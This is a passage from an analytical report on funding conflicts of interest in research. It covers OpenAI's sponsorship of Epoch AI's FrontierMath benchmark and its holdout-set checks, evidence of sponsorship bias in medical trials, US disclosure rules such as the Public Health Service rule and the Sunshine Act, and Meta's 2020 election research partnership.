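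The press covered the story within days. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had accused OpenAI of staging the o3 announcement to look closer to human-level AI than it was. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems in training o3. On 23 January, Epoch published a fuller account of the contract.

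### The contract

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes these terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can read every problem, and every solution except those to a separate set of 50.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
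- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose that OpenAI was involved.

Unlike some of OpenAI's outside testers, Epoch was free to publish an embarrassing score for an OpenAI model, but it could not tell readers that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch asked for permission to disclose the funding before it made the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch's clarification does not explain the delay.

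The contract also accounts for less of the nondisclosure than Besiroglu's apology suggested. Epoch acknowledged that it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it did not name the company, but it told only some of them. OpenAI's clause kept its name from the public, but Epoch was responsible for leaving the other contributors unaware that any AI company was involved.

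The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, which makes it hard to enforce, and it covered only training. A company could still test each trial version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on any of them. Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. His assurance is much broader than the verbal promise and may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check it.

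### How a holdout set checks a score

A holdout set is a group of problems that the tester keeps from the developer. The tester runs the model on these and on the problems the developer has seen, then compares the two scores. A model that has learned the answers will do much better on the problems its developer had; otherwise the scores should be close. Nobody has to trust the developer or inspect its training data, but the comparison works only if the developer cannot see the hidden problems and the two groups are about equally hard.

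Epoch did not have a finished holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's apology described an unseen set as already allowing independent checks, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

The plan had another weakness, because OpenAI would still receive the 50 problems, though without the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, pointed out that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps the same ones who had written them. He compared the company to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help. He was right that withholding the solutions only makes cheating more expensive, and OpenAI could easily have afforded it. But the company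 would have had to cheat on purpose and rely on several outside mathematicians to keep quiet. Withholding the solutions does protect against a likelier problem, answers ending up in the training data by accident.

Epoch's later Tier 4 has a stronger holdout. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could read all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 non-public problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. Romer's objection therefore applies to the lower tiers but not to Tier 4.

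Epoch has published separate scores for two of OpenAI's models. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row points towards an unfair advantage, and Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant. In Tier 4, both models did better on problems that OpenAI had never seen, which memorised answers cannot explain. Epoch found no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Over-fitting would mean that the model had become good at these particular problems without becoming good at mathematics.

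That is a fair reading, but the Tier 4 gap is so large that the 20 hidden problems were probably easier for AI models than the other 28. GPT-5 Pro had shown the same pattern earlier. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved over two runs were hidden ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If the hidden problems are easier, OpenAI could have had a modest advantage on the others without anyone noticing. Scores for competitors' models on the same two groups would help settle this, since those companies had seen neither. The holdout is also small. Each hidden Tier 4 problem is worth five percentage points, so the comparison can expose wholesale memorisation but not a much smaller advantage.

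### Epoch's test of o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) and other news reports compared this with OpenAI's 25%. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI cheated or lied, though the comparison makes that conclusion easy to draw.

The two tests differed in several ways. In December Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had said that o3 passed 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported. These settings let the model do far more computing than usual on each problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said that the public version was a different model and used less computing, according to BusinessGhana's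 *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had adapted the released version for speed and everyday use.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI adds that the gap may also reflect different problem sets, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290. This can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Assuming the larger set includes the smaller, even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on the smaller set. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the extra computing and the different model.

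Epoch's result is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI was entitled to see most of the solutions, and a model that had learned them would be very unlikely to get nine in ten problems wrong. Even 25% would be a poor score for such a model. The result is weaker evidence against subtler help, such as choosing between trial versions by their FrontierMath scores.

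Epoch independently tested the publicly available version of o3, which Romer had predicted OpenAI would never allow. But Epoch had no part in OpenAI's December test, so the widely reported 25% score is still OpenAI's own measurement.

### Contributors, readers and competitors

The secrecy harmed contributors by denying them informed consent. A mathematician might be willing to help outsiders measure AI but not to help a company improve it, or might have asked a company for higher pay. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken part had they known, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The six are not a representative sample of the more than 60 contributors, and people with complaints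 are more likely to speak up. But everyone who wrote problems, including those who would have agreed anyway, was entitled to know who would own the problems.

Disclosure before the mathematicians started work would have prevented this harm entirely. By January 2025 it was too late, because OpenAI already owned the problems and a contributor who objected presumably could not withdraw hers.

Readers of the December announcement saw a record score on what looked like a neutral test, and had no reason to suspect that the company with the record had access to the questions and most of the answers. Epoch's footnote did not help much because it named OpenAI but left out the company's ownership and access. A full disclosure would have given readers reason to treat the score with caution, but to work out how much to subtract, if anything, they also needed the holdout set and a test by Epoch.

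Disclosing the whole contract in November 2024 would not have helped OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic and Google. OpenAI could test every new version of a model on the problems whenever it liked, while its competitors mostly had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. Epoch could not correct this because it needed OpenAI's written permission to share anything. Only giving the problems to every developer or to none would have removed the harm.

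OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It paid for the work, clients usually own what they commission, Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed, and any competitor could have commissioned its own test. But a private test for one company's use would have attracted much less publicity than a benchmark that readers assumed was the same for everybody.

### How Epoch discloses funding now

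In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about company funding and data access before they take part, and to publish these arrangements without being asked. Outsiders cannot easily check what it tells contributors, but its public disclosures have improved greatly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for the version released in June 2026, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, repeats the funding note and adds that OpenAI's models are among those tested, so the information also reaches people who never visit Epoch's site.

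Epoch also discloses when a company pays for a test of its own model. xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025 and gave it computing credits. Epoch said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because network errors spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts. One case proves little, but Epoch did publish a poor result for a company that had paid it.

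Epoch AI's *Support Us* gives a longer list of Epoch's clients, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. That threshold seems high for an institute that ranks its clients' products, since a small job can lead to a larger one.

OpenAI appears on that list again in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's problems. Errors affected 42% of the original problems, and Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. A sponsor could gain from such an audit if the corrections favored its own models, but there is no sign that they did. Scores rose for all developers, the rankings stayed similar, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led when the new version came out, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

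Epoch has also built newer benchmarks that depend less on secrecy. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* opens by naming its funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there were no solutions for a sponsor to see. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed answers, and commits to offer it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". OpenAI has an engagement with Epoch for this benchmark too. These terms are much fairer to competitors than the 2024 contract, though a university may not be able to afford the fee.

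Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch added 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős to FrontierMath in September 2026. No developer can train a model on an answer that nobody has found. But a funder could still influence which problems Epoch chooses, and some choices would suit one company's models better than another's.

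## Medical research: what sponsorship does to findings, and what rules have done about it

Researchers have compared thousands of medical studies by who paid for them, but nobody has yet done this for AI safety research. On average, studies sponsored by a drug company are more favorable to its product than other studies are. The United States has two main sets of rules on financial conflicts of interest in medicine. One requires researchers with federal health grants to report their financial interests to their universities, and the other requires companies to report what they pay doctors.

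### Company-funded studies and their results

The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review covered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

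Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since the 95% confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. But Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as only moderate for results and low for conclusions.

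The review has much weaker evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on side effects, and the estimate was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. This limits how well the review applies to AI, because findings about harm are the closest medical equivalent to what AI safety researchers produce.

Cochrane found that sponsored and independent studies did equally well on the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Worse trial methods therefore don't seem to explain the difference in findings. These checks assess how well a trial answered its question, but not whether the sponsor chose a question that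 was likely to have a convenient answer.

Company-funded trials could also succeed more often without any bias, if companies pay only for trials of drugs that already look promising while public funders test drugs that are less likely to work. Lundh and colleagues still concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of existing studies can fully support. But they also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did, and better drugs cannot explain that.

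A newer analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, included 409 trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Results were also favourable in 91% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without. Both of these percentages are high partly because successful trials attract more citations. The difference between them is more informative, although trials with company authors are probably often the same ones that companies funded alone.

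Sponsored studies sometimes report smaller benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found that the independent studies reported larger benefits. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from its animal experiments. Even so, 18 of 19 company-funded studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance.

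### Reviews of passive smoking

The effect was much larger in tobacco research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

A BMJ news item at the time, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which misreads an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a roughly 90-fold difference. But the share of articles that found no harm was about seven times as high for authors with ties, which is still far more than the difference in Lundh and colleagues' review.

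One reason may be that a review's author has more freedom than someone who runs a trial. The author decides which studies to believe and how much weight to give each, while a trial has a protocol and a list of patients. If so, sponsorship should worry people more in fields without fixed methods, such as AI safety. The tobacco industry may also have picked authors who already doubted the danger. Readers could not judge for themselves, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

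### How a sponsor can shift findings without fraud

A sponsor can influence a study without any false data. Bero and her co-authors listed several ways, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported: through the question, the design, how researchers carry out the study, the analysis, selective reporting of results, and "spin" in the conclusions.

Suppose a company sells a new painkiller. It can test the drug against a placebo, which the drug will probably beat, and never test it against a cheap painkiller already on sale. If it does test the drug against a rival, it can use a low dose of the rival. It can also choose an outcome that favors its own drug, such as pain two hours after the dose, when the drug is strongest, rather than at eight hours. It can run five trials and publish only the two that went well, and a reviewer who checks the data in those two papers will find nothing wrong.

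Selective publication can have a large effect. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published reports of 74 antidepressant trials with the records of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought made them look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

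An AI company has the same choices when it sponsors a study of a new safeguard. It can compare the safeguard with a weak alternative, count only the attacks the safeguard was built to stop, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. The OpenAI agreement that requires testers to get written approval before publishing gives the company some control over whether such a study appears. AI researchers also have no regulator's file they can use to find out what is missing from the published research.

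### Jesse Gelsinger and Charles Nemeroff

Two scandals exposed different weaknesses in the American rules. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of a gene. He had been controlling his illness with drugs and a strict diet, and had volunteered for a safety trial that was not expected to cure him.

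James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company, Genovo, that helped fund the institute. He and the university owned shares in Genovo. The FDA found that Gelsinger's blood contained too much ammonia for him to qualify for the treatment, and that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. Nobody has shown that the shares caused these failures. The university later paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

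Disclosure did not protect Gelsinger. The consent form mentioned that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in the trial's success, but a teenager hoping to help other patients could hardly have worked out what this meant for his safety. The university also had its own conflict, because it held shares in Genovo while it was responsible for supervising Wilson's conflict of interest.

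In the second case, Charles Nemeroff, who led the psychiatry department at Emory University, hid income from his employer. Senator Charles Grassley asked drug companies what they had paid Nemeroff and compared their answers with what he had told Emory. In 2008 Grassley reported that Nemeroff had earned $2.8 million from companies between 2000 and 2007 and had failed to report at least $1.2 million of it.

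Nemeroff was leading a federally funded study of drugs made by GlaxoSmithKline. In 2004 he promised Emory that he would keep his income from GlaxoSmithKline below $10,000 a year, the level at which federal rules required him to report it. He earned about $170,000 from the company that year. He said he had followed the rules as he understood them. Emory removed him as head of department, and within about a year the University of Miami had hired him to lead psychiatry there.

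Emory could have found the discrepancy years earlier by asking the company, as Grassley did. But the federal rule relied, and still relies, on researchers' own disclosures.

### The Public Health Service rule

The rule covers research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies in the US health department that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2000), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the original 1995 version, which was already in force when Gelsinger died. The government tightened the rule in 2011 and gave universities until August 2012 to comply.

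| | 1995 rule | 2011 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Personal payments | Over $10,000 expected in the next 12 months | Over $5,000 in the past 12 months |
| Shares in a listed company | Worth over $10,000, or over 5% of the company | Added to payments and counted towards the $5,000 |
| Shares in a private company | Same test as for a listed company | Any amount |
| Who first decides what is relevant to the study | The researcher | The university |
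| What the funder learns | That a conflict exists | The company, the kind of interest, its approximate value and the plan for managing it |
| What the public can learn | Nothing required | Much the same, without the plan |

*Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires investigators to tell their university about any significant financial interest related to their professional work, including those of their spouse and dependent children. An investigator is anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the study, whatever their job title, and can be an outside collaborator. Besides payments and shares, investigators must report income from patents and most travel that a company paid for. They do not have to report their university salary, funds whose investments they do not control, or fees for lecturing at other universities.

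She must do this by the time she applies for the grant, then update the information every year and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. An official chosen by the university then decides whether the interest relates to the federally funded study and, if so, whether it could "directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of the research. Only an interest that meets both tests counts as a financial conflict of interest under the rule. These provisions were still in force in June 2026, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* shows.

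Before it spends any of the grant, the university must write a plan to manage each conflict. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives examples of what a plan may require:

- disclosure in publications and to patients who take part
- an independent monitor with the power to protect the study from bias
- a change to the research plan
- different duties for the researcher, or her removal from all or part of the study
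- the sale of shares, or an end to the relationship with the company.

The university reports the plan to the funder, including the researcher's role, how the conditions protect the study, and how the university will check that she follows them. It must also give the public her name, her role, the company and the approximate value of the interest, on a website or within five working days of a written request. If the university finds that it missed a conflict, it has 120 days to review whether the research was biased. If it finds bias, it must tell the funder, which can suspend the grant.

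The revision's treatment of private companies is its most useful part for a field full of start-ups. Shares in a private company have no market price, so a founder could honestly describe a stake as worth almost nothing shortly before it became very valuable. The 2011 rule requires her to report it whatever its value. A professor who owned a small part of a company like Gray Swan would have to report her stake even if she called herself an adviser.

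The revision did much less about the problems in the Gelsinger case. The rule still covers the interests of investigators and their families, so it doesn't require a university to report the shares it owns. The university also decides which of its researchers' interests count as conflicts, and the public has a right to learn only about those.

### The public record of payments

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. Grassley was one of its main sponsors. Companies had to start recording these payments in August 2013, and a public website called Open Payments has published the data since September 2014.

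Companies report their payments once a year. Doctors then have 45 days to check the entries and dispute mistakes before publication, according to the American Medical Association's guide *Physician financial transparency reports (Sunshine Act)*. The website divides the payments into general payments (such as meals, gifts and speaking fees), ownership interests, and research payments, as *Trends in Research Payments From Industry to Dermatologists* explains. Research accounts for over half of the money. In 2021 the government extended the reporting to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. The figures for 2025 appeared in the summer of 2026, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care.

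The American system is much more complete than the British one. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, drug industry associations run most payment databases in other countries, and many let doctors refuse to be named. In the United Kingdom, only an estimated 55% of payments are reported under the doctor's name. The doctors who refuse may well be those with the most to hide, so a voluntary record can mislead people who treat it as complete.

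Open Payments has made it far easier to catch people who do not disclose payments. Grassley needed the Senate's authority to get companies to reveal what they had paid Nemeroff. A decade later, journalists could use a public website to look up what companies had paid José Baselga of Memorial Sloan Kettering.

### Whether the rules changed behaviour

The best evidence that publishing payments to doctors affects what they prescribe comes from Massachusetts, which introduced its own public database of these payments in 2009. Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin followed the monthly prescriptions of 5,312 doctors over four years and compared those in Massachusetts with similar doctors in states without such a law. The UCLA Anderson Review reported that the Massachusetts doctors cut their prescriptions of heavily marketed brand-name drugs. But doctors who accepted the largest payments after the law took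 effect did not change their prescribing. Doctors who gave up payments to avoid looking unethical may account for the overall fall.

The federal law seems to have had a similar effect on at least one class of drugs. By one estimate, it reduced new prescriptions of brand-name statins by 7%, and by 15% among the doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most beforehand. Most of the fall came after companies began to record payments but before the records became public. If that estimate is right, doctors changed what they prescribed because they expected people to look at the records, and the change did not depend on patients doing so.

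Other studies have been less encouraging. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* describes an analysis of the earlier state databases that found very little switching from brand-name drugs to cheaper generics, and the small change could have been due to chance. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* points out that the favourable studies of the federal law covered only certain drugs and regions. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit would appear across medicine as a whole.

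The effect on payments is also unclear. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found no significant effect on travel payments in its main analysis. Further analysis suggested that the effect on meal payments varied by state and that companies were paying for fewer individual doctors to travel, so companies may have changed whom they paid more than how much they spent.

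Payments to doctors and their prescribing are still linked more than ten years after the law took effect. A study of multiple sclerosis drugs, reported by the health-care news site AJMC (2025), found that doctors who had received payments from a company were more likely to prescribe its drugs. Even payments made four years earlier were linked to a difference. The link was stronger for moderately effective drugs than for highly effective ones, as one would expect if marketing matters more where the medical case is weaker. The study could not rule out other explanations, such as companies choosing to pay doctors who already liked their drugs.

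The newest evidence on the accuracy of disclosure is the most discouraging. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* compared what surgeons disclosed at a professional society's meetings in 2023 and 2024 with the payments in the federal database. Of the 683 authors it could check, 165 had a significant potential conflict, and 82 of those had not disclosed it. The study reports that 88% of authors disclosed properly, but that figure includes the many who had nothing to disclose. About 45% of those who disclosed a significant interest still left out at least one company that had paid them.

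These surgeons must have known that anyone could check their statements against a public website. Some omissions were probably careless, since companies report even small payments and a surgeon may not think a meal worth mentioning. A society that wanted accurate disclosures could look up its speakers on that website before the meeting, which would be more reliable than asking them to remember.

Good evidence on the Public Health Service rule is harder to find, because universities' files on individual researchers are mostly private. In 2009, the health department's inspector general found weaknesses in how universities identified, managed and oversaw conflicts. NIH inspectors found that universities were often confused about who counted as an investigator and what they had to report. The text of the 2011 revision addressed both problems. It is much harder to establish whether the revision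 made any study more accurate, because that would require knowing what the same researchers would have found without it.

### The cost to collaboration

Universities and researchers objected to the 2011 revision before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) answered 136 comments on the proposal. Some commenters feared that stricter rules would discourage work with companies and so slow the development of new treatments. Others said there was too little evidence that financial interests had damaged federally funded research, and that nobody could therefore show that the new measures would help.

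Both objections had some merit. Companies paid for 57% of American biomedical research in 2003, and the share of academic researchers with company ties rose from 28% in a 1996 survey to 53% in one from 2007. A rule that made these relationships much harder could have delayed useful drugs. Everyone with a reportable interest also has to do the paperwork, including the many researchers whose interests could not affect their work.

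The Department of Health and Human Services replied that the rule did not forbid collaboration and that greater openness would help people trust the results. It accepted that the research on harm was limited, but said the rule's purpose was to prevent bias before anyone had to prove it. That is a fair answer to the objection about limited evidence. The department also asserted that collaboration would not suffer, but it did not measure the rule's effect, so that question remains open.

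The rule probably imposed only a modest burden, because it leaves universities so much freedom. They can let a researcher keep both her shares and her study if they appoint a monitor and disclose the interest. The department also declined to extend the rule in two ways that matter for AI. It left out non-financial interests, although it acknowledged that they can influence science. It refused a request to bar grant recipients from signing contracts that stop them publishing findings a company dislikes, saying this was beyond the rule's scope.

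### What the rules cover in AI safety research

The Public Health Service rule applies to institutions with grants from any of 11 agencies within the health department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research*. It does not cover AI safety research funded only by a company or a private foundation. The rule would cover an AI project if one of those agencies funded it, as NIH might fund a study of whether chatbots give patients dangerous advice.

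The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much academic computer science, is outside the health department and has its own policy. It also relies on universities to collect disclosures and manage conflicts, but it has long kept the older $10,000 threshold. A computer scientist with shares worth a few thousand dollars in a private AI company could therefore have to disclose them for a health grant but not for an NSF grant. The NSF has also generally expected universities to report only the conflicts they cannot manage satisfactorily.

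Universities may apply the stricter standard to all their research, whoever pays for it, but they would still miss many of the ties between AI companies and academic labs. The health rule covers personal payments, shares, patent income and travel. A company grant to the university does not normally count as the professor's own income, and free model credits for her lab are not a payment for her services. The rule also does not cover early access to a model or the hope of a job at the company. It would cover a stipend like the one Anthropic pays its fellows, which passes $5,000 in the second week, if the fellow went on to work on a health-funded study within a year.

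The Sunshine Act applies only to companies that make drugs, devices and other medical products, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to report under it what they pay a computer science professor. There appears to be no comparable public database for AI companies. Anyone checking whether a professor has disclosed all such payments still relies mostly on what she and the companies choose to publish.

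## Social media research done with the platforms

The American medical rules mostly deal with money. In 2020, seventeen academics agreed to study Facebook and Instagram with the company that owns both, without taking money from it. Their project is a close precedent for a joint paper between an AI company and a university lab, because company staff and outsiders designed experiments on the company's product. It also shows how much independence researchers gain by refusing payment.

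### The safeguards

Meta, whose name was still Facebook, announced the project in August 2020. Many people suspected that its platforms were making Americans more politically divided, but only the company could change what users saw and record how they reacted. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. Facebook (2020) promised most of the following protections at the start:

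- Meta did not pay the outside researchers, although it paid for the study.
- The lead academic authors had the final say on the plan of analysis, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers. The academics say they also had it over the papers' conclusions, as University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* notes.
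- The team registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance, so nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result.
- Meta could review a paper and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block publication.
- Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project at Facebook's invitation and was free to publish his own verdict.
- An ethics board reviewed the studies, and other researchers would later get the data, with identities removed, to rerun the analyses.

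The academics added some protections. They had a separate press team and kept Meta's press team out of their discussions about how to describe the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first findings until a few weeks before publication. On paper, all this gave the academics much more freedom than outside testers have under the OpenAI agreement that requires them to get written approval before they publish.

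### The chronological feed

Facebook uses an algorithm to choose which posts a user sees first. Some critics wanted it to show the newest posts first instead, hoping this would reduce polarisation. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how researchers tested the idea. Adults in the United States saw an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feed in August 2020. Those who agreed answered up to five surveys and shared records of their activity. The researchers randomly gave some of them a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the others with the algorithm.

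The volunteers were probably not typical users. In a companion experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation took part, and those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted their results by traits such as days active, number of friends and predicted political views to better represent ordinary users, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

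The people with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms and liked and commented less. On Facebook they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and about half as much uncivil content. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

Removing the algorithm for three months cannot show how years of exposure to it have affected people. The researchers warned that the period may have been too short, and that participants still saw posts shared by friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. The experiment also took place during an election campaign, when people are unlikely to soften their views.

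Meta interpreted the results more confidently. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Clegg (2023), its president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing little evidence that its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the papers and pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. The journal *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics controlled their papers' conclusions but could only delay Meta's account of them.

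### "Independence by permission"

Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing the project, including 350 online meetings, and conducted 41 interviews. Writing in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

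Meta kept the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with a platform often get access to such data by becoming temporary employees. This team refused, to avoid any financial tie, which made it more dependent on Meta's staff. Its members had to inspect the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Researchers at poorer universities could not easily copy this arrangement, because it required the academics to pay for their own assistants and press team.

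Meta also limited the experiments. The academics could switch features off or reorder a feed, but some of them wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation, and Meta refused. It could also reject requests on privacy or legal grounds.

The academics did not always know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. In one case the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused, so their paper did not include an analysis they had wanted. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, since another paper in the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

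Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. The recommendation also had innocent reasons, since experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed. But as a result, the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. Wagner said the team was writing 17 papers, and Iyer counted six of them in print by May 2025. One on how misinformation spread on Facebook did not appear until December 2024, after the next presidential election.

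Meta also supplied some of the project's basic measurements. A companion experiment, which reduced the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources, used Meta's software to classify people as liberal or conservative. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two of the outside academics, objects that findings built on a platform's classifiers are hard for others to replicate.

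Bak-Coleman and colleagues also raise a statistical complaint. In another of the project's experiments, people who left the platform before the election were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, which means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time if leaving had no effect. After the team corrected for the many outcomes it had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. Meta's own researchers had used a limit of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The correction was good practice, because testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. But the limit was less strict for benefits than for harms, which matters when comparing the two studies.

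### The feed that changed during the study

In a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a more basic problem with the chronological feed experiment. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the experiment had not reported these changes.

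The changes affected the comparison group. People who kept the algorithm were supposed to show what Facebook was normally like, but for part of the study their feed was unusually clean. The chronological feed would therefore have looked worse beside it than beside the ordinary one.

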